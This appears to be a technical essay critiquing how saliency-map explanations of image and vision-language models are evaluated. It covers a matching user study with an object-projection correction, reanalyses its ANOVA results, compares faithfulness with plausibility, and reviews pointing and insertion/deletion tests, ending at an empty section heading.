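A larger project involving two of the same researchers inspired the design of the user study. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) had 24 people rate explanations of image classifiers. The explanations came from 20 methods applied to 1,000 images. Some were saliency maps, and others were lists of concepts, such as the parts of an animal, that contributed to the prediction. Each explanation received five ratings on each of six questions, for a total of about 633,000 ratings, or more than 26,000 per person.

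The raters knew the predicted class and judged whether the explanation was consistent with how they would explain that class themselves, which is a measure of plausibility. They also answered questions about trust, ease of understanding, and how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image. On most questions, people preferred saliency maps to lists of concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a network to predict the ratings, so that developers could estimate human preferences for new explanations without recruiting anyone.

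They used several questions because an explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, a map that highlights a dog for the prediction "cat" may be easy to understand, but it isn't plausible. In a matching study, participants shown this map would answer "dog" and be wrong. Bilgiç and colleagues hid the prompt so that they could count errors of this kind.

### What participants saw

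The photographs were a random selection of 50 from the validation sets of Pascal VOC 2012 and MS COCO, two collections of everyday scenes with labelled objects. All of them contained at least two different objects. For each photograph, the researchers made maps for three concepts with five methods, with and without OSP, which gives

$$50 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}500 \text{ heatmaps.}$$

This allows only one model per method. Grad-CAM, LeGrad, AttentionCAM and CheferCAM all work with both CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model with a different training objective, and the benchmark scores below differ considerably between the two. The study description doesn't specify whether participants saw maps from CLIP or SigLIP.

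The 200 participants came from 21 countries on five continents, and the researchers set no requirements for taking part. Each person saw 31 heatmaps, including the attention check. The trials followed the same steps as the horse–dog example at the start. Bilgiç and colleagues call the final rating of the heatmap "trust".

Before the trials, a tutorial explained the colour scale, a rainbow from blue for low attention to red for high attention. Its examples used a photograph of a cat and a dog. The heatmap for "cat" had warm colours on the cat. For "sheep", which was not in the photograph, participants read that the heatmap for a missing object might look scattered or random, or highlight irrelevant areas, and that the correct answer was "None of them". A practice question followed.

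The tutorial told participants that the target could be absent, which they needed to know, but it also told them what a map for an absent target looks like. This gave them a reason to answer "None of them" whenever a map looked scattered, when some might otherwise have taken it for a poor map of the dog. That favors methods whose maps become scattered only when the target is missing over methods whose maps are always scattered. If a method produced only noise, a participant who followed the tutorial would answer "None of them" every time and be correct on a third of the trials, assuming one of the three concepts is always absent.

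This advice may have helped OSP. In the worked example, the corrected "sheep" map is zero on both animals. A real map would still have small values, and if the software divided each map by its own maximum, these would appear as bright spots scattered across the picture. The tutorial's advice about scattered maps would not help with the uncorrected map, which would show two red animals. A neutral instruction, such as "sometimes the object is not in the photograph", would avoid this imbalance.

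### Results

Bilgiç and colleagues report higher accuracy, confidence and trust with OSP than without it, regardless of participants' education or expertise in AI. They present the accuracy percentages only in charts. The text gives the results of a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the average differs between the five methods and between maps with and without OSP.

The test statistic $F$ compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. To see how large the effects are, it helps to convert $F$ into partial eta squared, the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects have been set aside. With $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the two numbers in brackets after $F$,

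$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{d_1 F}{d_1 F + d_2}.$$

For the effect of OSP on accuracy, $F(1,1950) = 149.8$ gives 149.8/(149.8 + 1950), or about 0.07. For the effect of the method, $F(4,1950) = 87.1$ gives 348.4/(348.4 + 1950), or about 0.15. The table also shows this conversion for the two ratings. All six effects are significant ($p < 0.001$).

| Measure | Method, F(4,1950) | Method, partial eta squared | OSP, F(1,1950) | OSP, partial eta squared |
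|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1 | 0.15 | 149.8 | 0.07 |
| Confidence | 20.4 | 0.04 | 38.2 | 0.02 |
| Trust | 74.8 | 0.13 | 160.6 | 0.08 |

The choice of saliency method explained about twice as much of the variation in accuracy as OSP did. OSP has the larger $F$ value only because the method effect is averaged over four comparisons. Someone who wants readable maps should therefore choose the method carefully before considering OSP.

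Confidence changed less than accuracy, possibly because some maps were misleading. If the map for "sheep" puts a bright red patch on the dog, a participant can be wrong but quite sure, so a better map would raise accuracy but not confidence. Participants rated their trust in the maps after learning the correct answer, and people who have just found out that a map misled them will naturally give it a low rating.

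A two-way analysis can also test whether OSP helps some methods more than others, but Bilgiç and colleagues report only the two main effects. Their text doesn't give separate accuracies for present and absent targets either. Both results would help a user decide whether to apply OSP to a particular method.

### Reconstructing the trials and the analysis

Two hundred people each completed 30 scored trials, which makes 6,000 trials, or four for each of the 1,500 heatmaps. Bilgiç and colleagues write that four participants saw each of the 50 images, but that would make only 200 trials, so they almost certainly mean that four participants saw each heatmap.

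The figure of 1,950 in the analysis of variance should equal the number of values minus ten, since this is a two-way analysis with ten groups, so there were probably 1,960 values. That equals 196 × 10, and 196 of the 200 participants (98%) passed the attention check. The researchers most likely excluded the other four, then averaged each remaining person's answers for each of the ten combinations of method and OSP. With 30 trials per person, each average would come from three answers, perhaps one for each of the three concepts.

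If so, the size of the OSP effect can be estimated without the charts. There would be 980 values with OSP and 980 without, and the difference between their averages, in standard deviations of the values within a group, would be

$$\sqrt{149.8\left(\frac{1}{980}+\frac{1}{980}\right)} \approx 0.55.$$

If accuracy was about 60%, the average of three right-or-wrong answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/3}$, or 28 percentage points. OSP would then have raised accuracy by about 0.55 × 28, or roughly 15 points. The 60% is a guess, but any accuracy between 40% and 80% gives a gain of 13 to 16 points. By the same reasoning, the best and worst of the five methods were probably 20 to 35 points apart. The researchers do not report these differences, which are inferred from the published statistics.

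This also explains why a partial eta squared of 0.07 can go with a sizeable improvement. Averages of three answers are very noisy, and the noise counts as variation that OSP doesn't explain. If each participant had judged 30 maps per condition instead of three, partial eta squared would be larger for the same gain in accuracy.

The analysis seems to treat the 1,960 values as independent, although each person contributed ten and everyone judged maps of the same 50 photographs. Ignoring the repeated people probably does little harm, since everyone appears to have seen all ten conditions. The repeated photographs are a bigger concern. Dividing $F$ by the design effect of 12.9 from the previous section, which assumed a correlation of 0.10 between answers about the same image, gives 11.6 for accuracy and 3.0 for confidence. With 50 photographs, a value above about 4 is significant, so the improvement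 in accuracy remains significant but the confidence effect does not. This correction is harsh, because comparing maps of the same photograph removes some of the shared difficulty, but it shows that the accuracy result is more secure than the confidence result.

An average improvement of 15 points could mean 15 points for each of the three concepts, or 45 points for the absent object and nothing for the two objects in the photograph.

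### A dictionary made of the answer options

The biggest problem with the user study is the dictionary. Bilgiç and colleagues used long word lists for their benchmarks, but lists of three for the user study: the two objects in the photograph and one absent object. Removing the target from itself would leave nothing, so for "dog" OSP must have removed "sheep" and "horse", the wrong animal among the answer options.

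On absent-object trials, the dictionary matches the answer choices even more closely. For "sheep", OSP removed "dog" and "horse", the only two objects participants could name. In the worked example, this leaves both animals at zero, as they must be for people to answer "None of them".

The methods without OSP received only the prompt, while those with OSP also received a list of the scene's contents. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from the projection, the list or both. Because the dictionaries list the scene's contents, they also break the rule that a saliency method should not receive the answer options.

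A reasonable defence of the user study is that it is realistic for a researcher inspecting a photograph, who can see the horse and the dog and could type both names into the software. It is less realistic for someone who has thousands of photographs and no record of what is in them, or who wants to use the map to find out whether an object is present.

Even when a list is available, OSP should be compared with other ways of using it. One simple way is to make an ordinary map for each name on the list and, at each location, keep the target's value only if no other name has a higher one. In the worked example, the horse has a value of 1.0 for "horse" and 0.6 for "dog", so this rule removes it from the "dog" map and leaves the dog at 1.0. It also empties the "sheep" map, because both animals match their own names better. The rule separates the targets in this example as well as OSP does, without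 any projection. OSP might do better on real maps, which are less tidy, but finding out would require a study that gives both methods the same list.

### Benchmark results with general dictionaries

Bilgiç and colleagues tested OSP on the benchmarks with four kinds of dictionary, none of which depends on what is in the photograph. One contains the names of all the other classes in the dataset, and another adds related words from WordNet, a database of how English words relate to one another. For the other two, they asked a language model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-OSS 120B, to suggest 40 words for each target: 15 for things that look similar, 15 for things that often appear in the same scene, and ten broader or narrower terms.

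The main benchmark, ImageNet-Segmentation, has 4,276 images with the objects outlined. The researchers made one map for the object in the picture and one for an absent object, and pooled the pixels of both maps. They calculated the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random pixel on the object in the correct map has a higher value than a random pixel from the background or from the absent object's map. A score of 50 means the maps contain no information. A method scores higher if it finds the object and keeps the absent object's map weak.

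With every dictionary, OSP raised the average over nine combinations of method and model. Much of the gain comes from one combination, AttentionCAM on CLIP, which started at 53 on ImageNet and 54 on COCO, hardly better than chance. The table shows the average gain in points with and without that combination. The averages without it are recalculated from the individual results.

| Dictionary | ImageNet, all nine | ImageNet, without AttentionCAM on CLIP | COCO, all nine | COCO, without AttentionCAM on CLIP |
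|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 3.44 | 1.05 | 5.79 | 2.46 |
| Class names and WordNet | 3.47 | 1.03 | 4.64 | 1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.87 | 3.59 | 4.47 | 1.57 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.61 | 4.91 | 5.48 | 2.08 |

All the average improvements remain positive, so OSP does not depend on knowing the contents of the photograph. But the improvement is usually small, and OSP seems to help most where the original maps are bad. LeGrad was the best of the four methods on CLIP without correction, and OSP lowered its score in five of eight tests, by up to 3.65 points. AttentionCAM gained between 11 and 33 points on CLIP, but it still scored below uncorrected LeGrad in all eight tests.

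It is also unclear what the COCO results measure. Bilgiç and colleagues write that their program picked the absent class from other objects in the image's metadata. If this means objects labelled in the same photograph, they were not absent, and the COCO scores are a useful test of how well the maps separate two objects that are both there, but not a test of hallucination.

The researchers also used 20 sample images to choose OSP's settings for each method, model and dictionary, partly by how much the settings raised this score. Twenty images are too few to fit the settings closely to a benchmark of thousands, so the tuning probably explains little of the gain. But a user with a new model would need some labelled images to find good settings.

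Dictionary size is not a concern. With LeGrad on CLIP and words from Gemini, three words raised the score by 2.04 points, five by 2.54 and eighty by 1.78, so three general words can be enough for a small improvement. The user study also used three words, but they included the objects in the photograph.

These scores can't show how many of the 15 or so points in the user study would remain with a general dictionary. A gain of 3 points in the ranking of pixels may make no difference to a viewer looking at a coloured blob, or it may be enough to move the brightest spot from the horse to the dog. A small follow-up study could test this by making OSP maps for the same photographs with one of the general dictionaries, which would add 50 × 3 × 5 = 750 heatmaps. With four viewers per heatmap and 30 trials per person, it would need 100 more participants.

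## What a correct answer says about the model

In the horse–dog trial, "dog" is the correct answer because the researchers used "dog" as the prompt. The answer key records only the prompt, not whether the model's score for "dog" came from the animal, its lead or the lawn behind it. A high rate of correct answers shows that people can match maps to prompts, but concluding that the maps are faithful requires a further argument.

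### From the answer to the model

The argument consists of three claims:

1. Participants picked the target because of the map.
2. The map led them to the target because it highlights the target object.
3. The map highlights the object because the model's score depends on the object.

Researchers can test whether the map influenced the answers by using control maps and a run without maps. Because participants sometimes find the target in another way, such as from a pattern learned through feedback, researchers can also compare the map with the object's outline to test whether it highlights the object. Neither test involves the model, so neither shows whether the model's score depends on the dog. Recruiting more participants won't show this either, because they never see what happens to the score when the dog is removed from the image.

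In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject tests that rely on human labels, since these bring in ideas about what the model should do.

The objection also applies to matching studies, even though their participants don't judge the quality of a map. The prompt has the same role as a human label. Counting "dog" as the correct answer assumes that a good map for "dog" points at the dog.

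### The four cases

A map may or may not point at the object, and the model's score may or may not depend on the object.

| | Score depends on the object | Score depends on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Map points at the object** | Map can be faithful; participants are usually correct | Map is unfaithful; participants are usually correct |
| **Map points elsewhere** | Map is unfaithful; participants are usually wrong | Map can be faithful; participants are usually wrong |

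The table has "can be" in two places because a saliency map may highlight something other than what the model's score depends on. It may highlight the dog's tail when the score depends on its head, or the grass when the score depends on the dog's lead.

A faithful map leads participants to the wrong answer when the model recognises an object by its surroundings. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes such a case with boats. It compares a deep neural network with a model based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises how small patches of a picture differ from typical ones. Their average precisions on boats were similar, at 77.20% for the deep network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector model. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's score among the pixels, mostly highlighted the boat for the deep network and the water below it for the Fisher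 vector model.

Suppose a matching study includes the Fisher vector model's map for a photograph of a boat, with a dog standing on the jetty. The options are "boat", "dog" and "None of them". The map highlights the water in red, so participants will probably answer "None of them", which counts as wrong. The saliency method loses a point even though its map accurately shows that the model relies on water to recognize boats. A developer would want to know about this weakness, because the model will probably miss a boat on a trailer.

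The evidence that the water map is faithful is good but indirect. When the researchers added noise to the regions with the highest LRP values first, the Fisher vector model's scores fell faster than when they chose regions at random. That test covered the model's maps in general and didn't single out the water. The evidence is more direct for its "horse" maps, which highlighted a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that adding such a tag to a photograph of a car changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse".

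Vision-language models also use an object's surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) grouped CLIP's predictions by background and found that CLIP often predicted "locomotive" or "bullet train" when the background contained railway tracks, even when the labelled object was something else.

The opposite error is harder to notice, because if a map highlights the boat when the model used the water, participants answer correctly and the developer sees no reason to investigate. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether someone will reoffend and an explanation for it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

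*Shared Interest* (2021) also measures how much maps overlap with objects, but combines this with whether the model's prediction was correct. In one photograph, the model correctly predicted "snowmobile" and the map highlighted a helmet. *Shared Interest* interprets this as the model using the helmet, which assumes that the map is faithful. If it isn't, the model may have used the snowmobile, and the overlap would be the same.

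A dermatologist who looked at saliency maps from a skin cancer model was especially interested in those that included skin around the lesion, because cancer cells can extend beyond its visible edge. This is a medical reason for a model to use the surrounding skin, but it isn't evidence that this model did.

### How a faithful method can score lower than an outline

Suppose that a model's score depends on the object in 70% of photographs and on the background in the other 30%. People correctly identify the target from 95% of maps that highlight the object and 20% of maps that highlight the background. The 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three options, because a highlighted background gives people a reason to answer "None of them". A perfectly faithful method then scores

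$$0.7\times0.95 + 0.3\times0.20 = 72.5\%.$$

A program could find the named object and paint its outline red without using the model. Its maps would always highlight the object, so its correct-answer rate would be 95%. Replacing the faithful method with this program would raise that rate by 22.5 points and remove all information about the model from the maps.

With these figures, the correct-answer rate $A$ depends only on $q$, the share of maps that highlight the object:

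$$A = 0.95q + 0.20(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{A-0.20}{0.75}.$$

If a method scores 80%, its maps highlight the object in 80% of photographs. Since the model uses the object in only 70%, at least one map in ten is unfaithful.

A score of exactly 72.5% doesn't prove that the maps are faithful, because they may highlight the object in the wrong photographs. If the model used the object in 70 of 100 photographs and the background in the other 30, the maps could at worst highlight the object in all 30 background photographs and in only 40 of the other 70. They would then highlight the object 70 times, as faithful maps would, but 60 of the 100 maps would be wrong about what the model used.

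By the same figures, 92% of correct answers with the faithful method (66.5 of every 72.5) come from photographs where the model used the object. With the outline program, the share is 70%, which is what we would have assumed without any answers. A correct answer is therefore evidence about the model only if the maps are faithful, which the study was supposed to establish.

People can make better decisions with an explanation that has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a language model's outputs by highlighting random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they would accept more correct outputs and reject more wrong ones.

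Looking at the maps more carefully doesn't solve the problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the model, can look like a plausible explanation. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), people can't tell by looking whether they are seeing such an image or a map that does depend on the model.

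### Faithful maps for absent objects

The model computes its "sheep" score from whatever is in the photograph, so the horse may raise that score even when there is no sheep. Counting "None of them" as correct on absent-object trials assumes, however, that nothing should be highlighted for "sheep" if the photograph doesn't contain one.

The example from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its three word vectors each have length 1, any two of them have a cosine of 0.6, and each animal's region has the same vector as the animal's name. Suppose the photograph's vector is the sum of the two region vectors, so that covering an animal removes its vector from the sum. The table shows the scores as dot products and as cosines, which are the dot products divided by the length of the photograph's vector. This length is $\sqrt{1+1+2\times0.6}$, or 1.79, when both animals are visible.

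| Score | Both visible | Horse covered | Dog covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sheep", dot product | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Sheep", cosine | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Dog", dot product | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "Dog", cosine | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Covering either animal lowers the "sheep" score, whichever way we calculate it. A "sheep" map that highlights both animals is therefore faithful in this example, and a blank map is not. A participant who sees the highlighted horse and answers "horse" gives a sensible answer to the question of which class the model is focusing on, but it counts as wrong.

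For "dog", the horse's effect depends on which score is used. The horse raises the dot product by 0.60 but lowers the cosine by 0.11, because it makes the photograph's vector longer and turns it away from "dog". A "dog" map that colors the horse red is faithful to the dot product but not to the cosine. The ghost signal that Bilgiç and colleagues want to remove may therefore be an error in the map or a real part of the score, and researchers have to test the model to find out which.

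*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that real models respond to other content when an object is missing. The vision-language model it tested still reported the missing object in 64.8% of images from which software had removed it, 61.2% of images with only a background, and 56.0% of images with only a contextual cue. These were controlled test images, so the rates may not apply to ordinary photographs. But whenever the model reported an object that wasn't there, a faithful saliency map would have to highlight something else.

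If that something is part of the background, the map can score well by accident. Suppose a model recognises trains by their tracks, and its "train" map highlights the tracks in a photograph of a horse and a dog beside a railway. Participants will probably answer "None of them", which is correct. If the photograph also contains a train and "train" is an option, the same answer to the same highlighted tracks is wrong, though the map may be equally faithful in both trials.

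### Evidence specific to a word

Users often want to see the evidence for one word in particular, and a map that highlights every animal for every animal name doesn't help them. Someone who asks for a "sheep" map rarely wants to learn that horses look somewhat like sheep. This is a good argument for the corrected maps of Bilgiç and colleagues, even if the original maps were faithful.

Researchers working on ordinary classifiers have made similar arguments. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) proposes maps that explain why a model predicted P rather than Q. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), LRP produced almost the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" for a photograph of both animals. With a contrastive version of LRP, the map for "zebra" highlighted only the zebra.

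One simple way to make a contrastive map is to explain the probability that the model assigns to a class instead of its raw score, an approach that *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) successfully applied to several saliency methods. With only two classes, whose raw scores are $y_{\text{dog}}$ and $y_{\text{horse}}$, the gradient of the softmax probability of "dog" is

$$\nabla p_{\text{dog}} = p_{\text{dog}}\,(1-p_{\text{dog}})\,(\nabla y_{\text{dog}} - \nabla y_{\text{horse}}).$$

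Fur that raises both raw scores equally cancels out in the probability, while a feature that raises only the "dog" score still affects it. Both maps can be faithful, one to the raw score and the other to the probability.

The projection method also changes the score. If $s_{\text{dog}}$ and $s_{\text{horse}}$ are the photograph's original scores, the altered query for "dog" gives it a score of

$$s' = \frac{s_{\text{dog}} - 0.6\,s_{\text{horse}}}{0.8}.$$

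With the dot products from the example, $s'$ is 0.8 when both animals are visible. It stays at 0.8 when someone covers the horse and falls to 0 when someone covers the dog. The corrected map, with 0.8 on the dog and 0 on the horse, describes this new score exactly.

Using corrected maps is reasonable if users know which score the maps explain. Researchers should also test the maps against that score. Bilgiç and colleagues made maps with the altered query but measured the model's response with the original query. Their faithfulness test shows whether the corrected maps also describe the original score, but not how well they describe the score from the altered query.

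However, contrastive maps can hide a fault in the model. Suppose water raises the scores for both "boat" and "ship". A map of why the model chose "boat" rather than "ship" leaves out the water, and the remaining highlights may be on the hull. Participants will identify the boat, but the model will still have trouble with boats on land. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. A developer who wants to know why the model says "boat" at all needs a map that includes the water.

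### How people read a map

The worked example assumed that people read maps much better when the object is highlighted. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that this is because people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves for each possible answer, and favour the answer with the closest match.

They tested the theory with 89 photographs. The classifier ResNet-50 had labeled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two class names the model had given it. One was the true label, and the other was the model's wrong answer or, if the model was right, a class it often confuses with the true one. After exclusions, the study had 46 participants who saw saliency maps and 41 who saw only the photographs. The researchers made each map from 1,000 random masks, much as RISE does.

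An answer was correct if it matched the model's own classification, whereas in a matching study the prompt determines the correct answer. The classification still doesn't show which part of the photograph the model used. Yang and colleagues call the share of correct predictions "fidelity", which is not the same as faithfulness.

In a separate drawing experiment, 65 people drew around the object named by the true label in each photograph. Another 72 drew around the regions they believed "the robot" had used for the other label. The researchers averaged the drawings for each label and measured the cosine similarity between the model's map and each average, treating both as lists of pixel values.

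For a map $e$ and a possible answer $c$, the theory combines this similarity with people's expectations:

$$P(c\mid e) \propto P(c)\,\exp\!\big[-\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(e,e_c))\big].$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of people who chose $c$ without a map, $e_c$ is the average drawing for $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly similarity affects the answer. The following examples use invented values, with $\lambda = 2$ and no initial preference. If the map for the horse–dog photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to the dog drawing and 0.3 to the horse drawing, the odds in favour of "dog" are $e^{2\times0.6}$, or about 3.3 to 1, so 77% of people should choose it. For the boat and the dog on the jetty, a map of the water might have a similarity of 0.2 to the boat drawing and 0.1 to the dog drawing. The odds in favour of "boat" are then about 1.2 to 1, so 55% should choose it, compared with 50% if people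 guessed between the two.

Without maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, which suggests that they expected the model to classify photographs as they would. The shares of correct predictions below come from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Model's classification | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86% | 83% |
| Wrong | 33% | 47% |

Maps helped people recognise the model's mistakes, but people still predicted fewer than half of those mistakes correctly, even though they had only two options. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the map than without it.

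The theory's predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. Some of this agreement comes from the answers people gave without maps, which the theory uses as its starting point. Including the comparison with drawings reduced the mean squared error on photographs left out of the fitting by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024), which is better evidence than the correlation that the comparison matters.

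These results support the theory, but they don't prove that people imagine a drawing when they see a map. The drawings also represent a consensus, because Yang and colleagues excluded people whose drawings differed too much from the average, including 95 of the 160 who drew the true label. The stricter limit they had planned gave similar results.

If people do read maps this way, that would explain the outline program's high score. The people who drew the true label were told to enclose the object, so their drawings look almost the same as the program's output. Developers who choose saliency methods by correct-answer rate will tend to get maps that resemble people's drawings, whether or not the model processes images as people do.

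### When a wrong answer counts against the map

If people fail to match a saliency map to its object, that can be evidence against the map, but researchers first need to show two things. Tests on the model must show that its score depends on the object in the photographs used. Tests with control maps must show that people can read the display, as they would if people correctly identified 95% of outline maps in the same colours.

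If participants then identify the target from only 30% of a method's maps, the formula above gives $q = (0.30-0.20)/0.75$, or 13%. The score depends on the object in all of the photographs, but the maps highlight it in only about 13% of them, so about 87% of the maps are misleading. The cause may be the method's calculation or the way the software scales its values. Researchers can check this by looking at the raw maps.

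Both conditions are necessary. Without the tests on the model, perfectly faithful maps could produce the same 30% if the model used the object in only 13% of photographs. Without the outline maps, unclear colours or confusing answer options could produce it.

The same reasoning applies to two targets in one photograph. If the "dog" score depends only on the dog and the "horse" score only on the horse, identical maps for the two scores can't both be faithful. So how specific an explanation is to its target can also matter for faithfulness, although *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats specificity as part of plausibility.

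A method that fails in this way on small, distant animals may still be good enough for large ones. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to be unfaithful for some inputs, because an explanation simplifies what the model does. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

A high correct-answer rate under the same conditions is much weaker evidence in the method's favour. When the model's score depends on the object in every photograph, participants would answer correctly 95% of the time with either a faithful method or the outline program. To tell the two apart, researchers need photographs where the model's score depends on something else, such as the horse pictures with a copyright tag. A faithful "horse" map for the Fisher vector model should highlight the corner of the picture, so most participants should answer incorrectly.

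## Tests of faithfulness to run beside the matching study

A program that paints an object's outline red can do as well in a matching study as a faithful saliency method. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the picture or the model and record what happens to the model's score or the map. Tests that only compare the map with the object don't help, even when a computer runs them.

### Automatic pointing

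The pointing game is the automatic counterpart of a matching study. Someone draws a box around the dog in a photograph, and a program finds the point where the "dog" map is highest. If the point is inside the box, it counts as a hit, and the method's score is the share of photographs that are hits. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used the test with a 15-pixel tolerance, so a peak just outside the box still counted.

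A single point is a poor summary of what a viewer sees. The map may have its peak on the dog and most of its colour on the horse. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, used a version called the energy pointing game, which takes the whole map into account. For a map $S$ and a box $B$, the score is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{p\in B}S(p)}{\sum_{p}S(p)},$$

the share of the map's total value that falls inside the box. Neither version has a fixed chance level. A dog that fills 40% of the picture gets 40% of random points, so researchers should compare the result with a random map or a blob in the centre.

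Grids give the test a known chance level. Researchers join four photographs, each with a different object, into a two-by-two grid. They make a map for one object and calculate the share of the map's total value that falls in that object's quarter. A map that doesn't depend on the target averages 25% if each object is the target equally often. The grid is also more lenient than a bounding box, because highlighted water around a boat is still in the boat's quarter. However, the model may not have been trained on such pictures, and its "boat" score may respond to something in a neighbouring photograph, in which case a faithful map would score lower for highlighting it.

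Automatic pointing is practical to run on thousands of photographs, so it is useful for choosing methods or settings before recruiting anyone. It can't replace trials with an absent object, because those photographs have no box to hit. It also scores maps against the same correct answers as the matching study. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such scoring is based on the assumption that a map for a label should overlap with the box a person drew for it. The outline program would get a perfect score on both the pointing game and the grid, so a high score on either adds no evidence about the model.

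### Insertion and deletion curves

Removal tests measure the model's response. To draw a deletion curve, a program

1. ranks all locations by their value in the map,
2. removes the highest-ranked part of the picture, fills the gap and records the model's score for the target,
3. repeats this until it has removed the whole picture, and
4. calculates the area under the curve of scores.

With equal steps and scores $s_0, s_1,\dots,s_K$, the area is

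$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}.$$

A small area is good because it means the score fell early. An insertion curve runs the other way, from an empty or blurred picture to the full one, so a large area is good. The invented scores below are for two "dog" maps of the same photograph.

| Share of picture removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
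| Map of the dog | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.195 |
| Random map | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.515 |

These curves don't depend on where a person expects the highlights to be. If a model recognises boats by the water, a map of the water gets a smaller area under the deletion curve than a map of the boat. Removal is therefore the most direct automatic test, but it has several weaknesses.

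The edited pictures are unlike anything the model saw in training. A dog-shaped grey hole still shows the dog's outline, so the score may stay high although the animal is gone. The sharp edges of a black patch may lower the score wherever the patch is. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for small regions that let a network keep at least 90% of its confidence. They found such regions in more photographs when they blurred the rest of the picture than when they blacked it out, and they suspect that the false edges around black areas lowered the scores.

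Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how much the fill matters for MorphoSHAP, their method based on nested shapes. They calculated its curves with six fills on a sample of 200 ordinary and satellite photographs.

| Fill for removed parts | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the picture | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
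| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

The insertion score varies by almost 0.10 with the choice of fill, although Prabhakaran and colleagues call the method robust to that choice. White gives a worse insertion score than grey but a better deletion score. Many published comparisons rank methods by smaller differences, so researchers should repeat the test with at least two fills and trust only the rankings that stay the same.

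Models can also have more than one sufficient piece of evidence. Suppose that the "dog" score is 0.9 whenever the head or the tail is visible and 0.1 when neither is. Covering either part alone doesn't change the score, but covering both lowers it to 0.1. Insertion would reveal that each part is sufficient, because adding either one to an empty picture raises the score to 0.9. In their most thorough search, Shitole and colleagues found two or more separate sufficient regions in about 18% of ImageNet photographs. They also report an average of nearly two per photograph, which doesn't fit the 18% figure and would make the problem more common.

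Insertion and deletion can rank methods differently. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' ImageNet results, Integrated Gradients had the second-best deletion score of eleven methods (0.144) but the worst insertion score (0.435). This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, and its maps consist of scattered pixels. Removing those pixels probably ruins the whole picture quickly, while adding them to a blank one produces only speckles.

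### MorphoSHAP's lead over Grad-CAM

On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP's average insertion score was 0.876, compared with 0.685 for Grad-CAM. It also did better on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.126 to Grad-CAM's 0.253. Yet people named objects about equally well from the two methods' cut-outs.

These results are compatible because the curves measure the model's score, while the naming task measures what people recognise. But the curves also give MorphoSHAP an advantage that the naming task ruled out by revealing equal areas. According to the paper's appendix, the program inserts and deletes each method's own units, which are whole shapes for MorphoSHAP and pixels or regions for the others. If a photograph has ten shapes and the most important one covers 40% of it, MorphoSHAP's first of ten steps reveals that 40%, while a pixel-based method has revealed only 10% at the same point on its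 curve.

MorphoSHAP also replaces missing shapes with the same grey it used to calculate their importance, so the test repeats the conditions that produced the method's ranking. A fairer comparison would remove equal areas for every method and use a fill that none of them used to make their maps.

The lead also varied by model, from 0.18 on ResNet-50 to 0.26 on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.48 on the transformer ViT-B/16. The plain average of Grad-CAM's three scores is 0.57, but the published average is 0.685, which probably gives the models unequal weight. MorphoSHAP may well be the more faithful method, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

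### Deletion scores for maps of human attention

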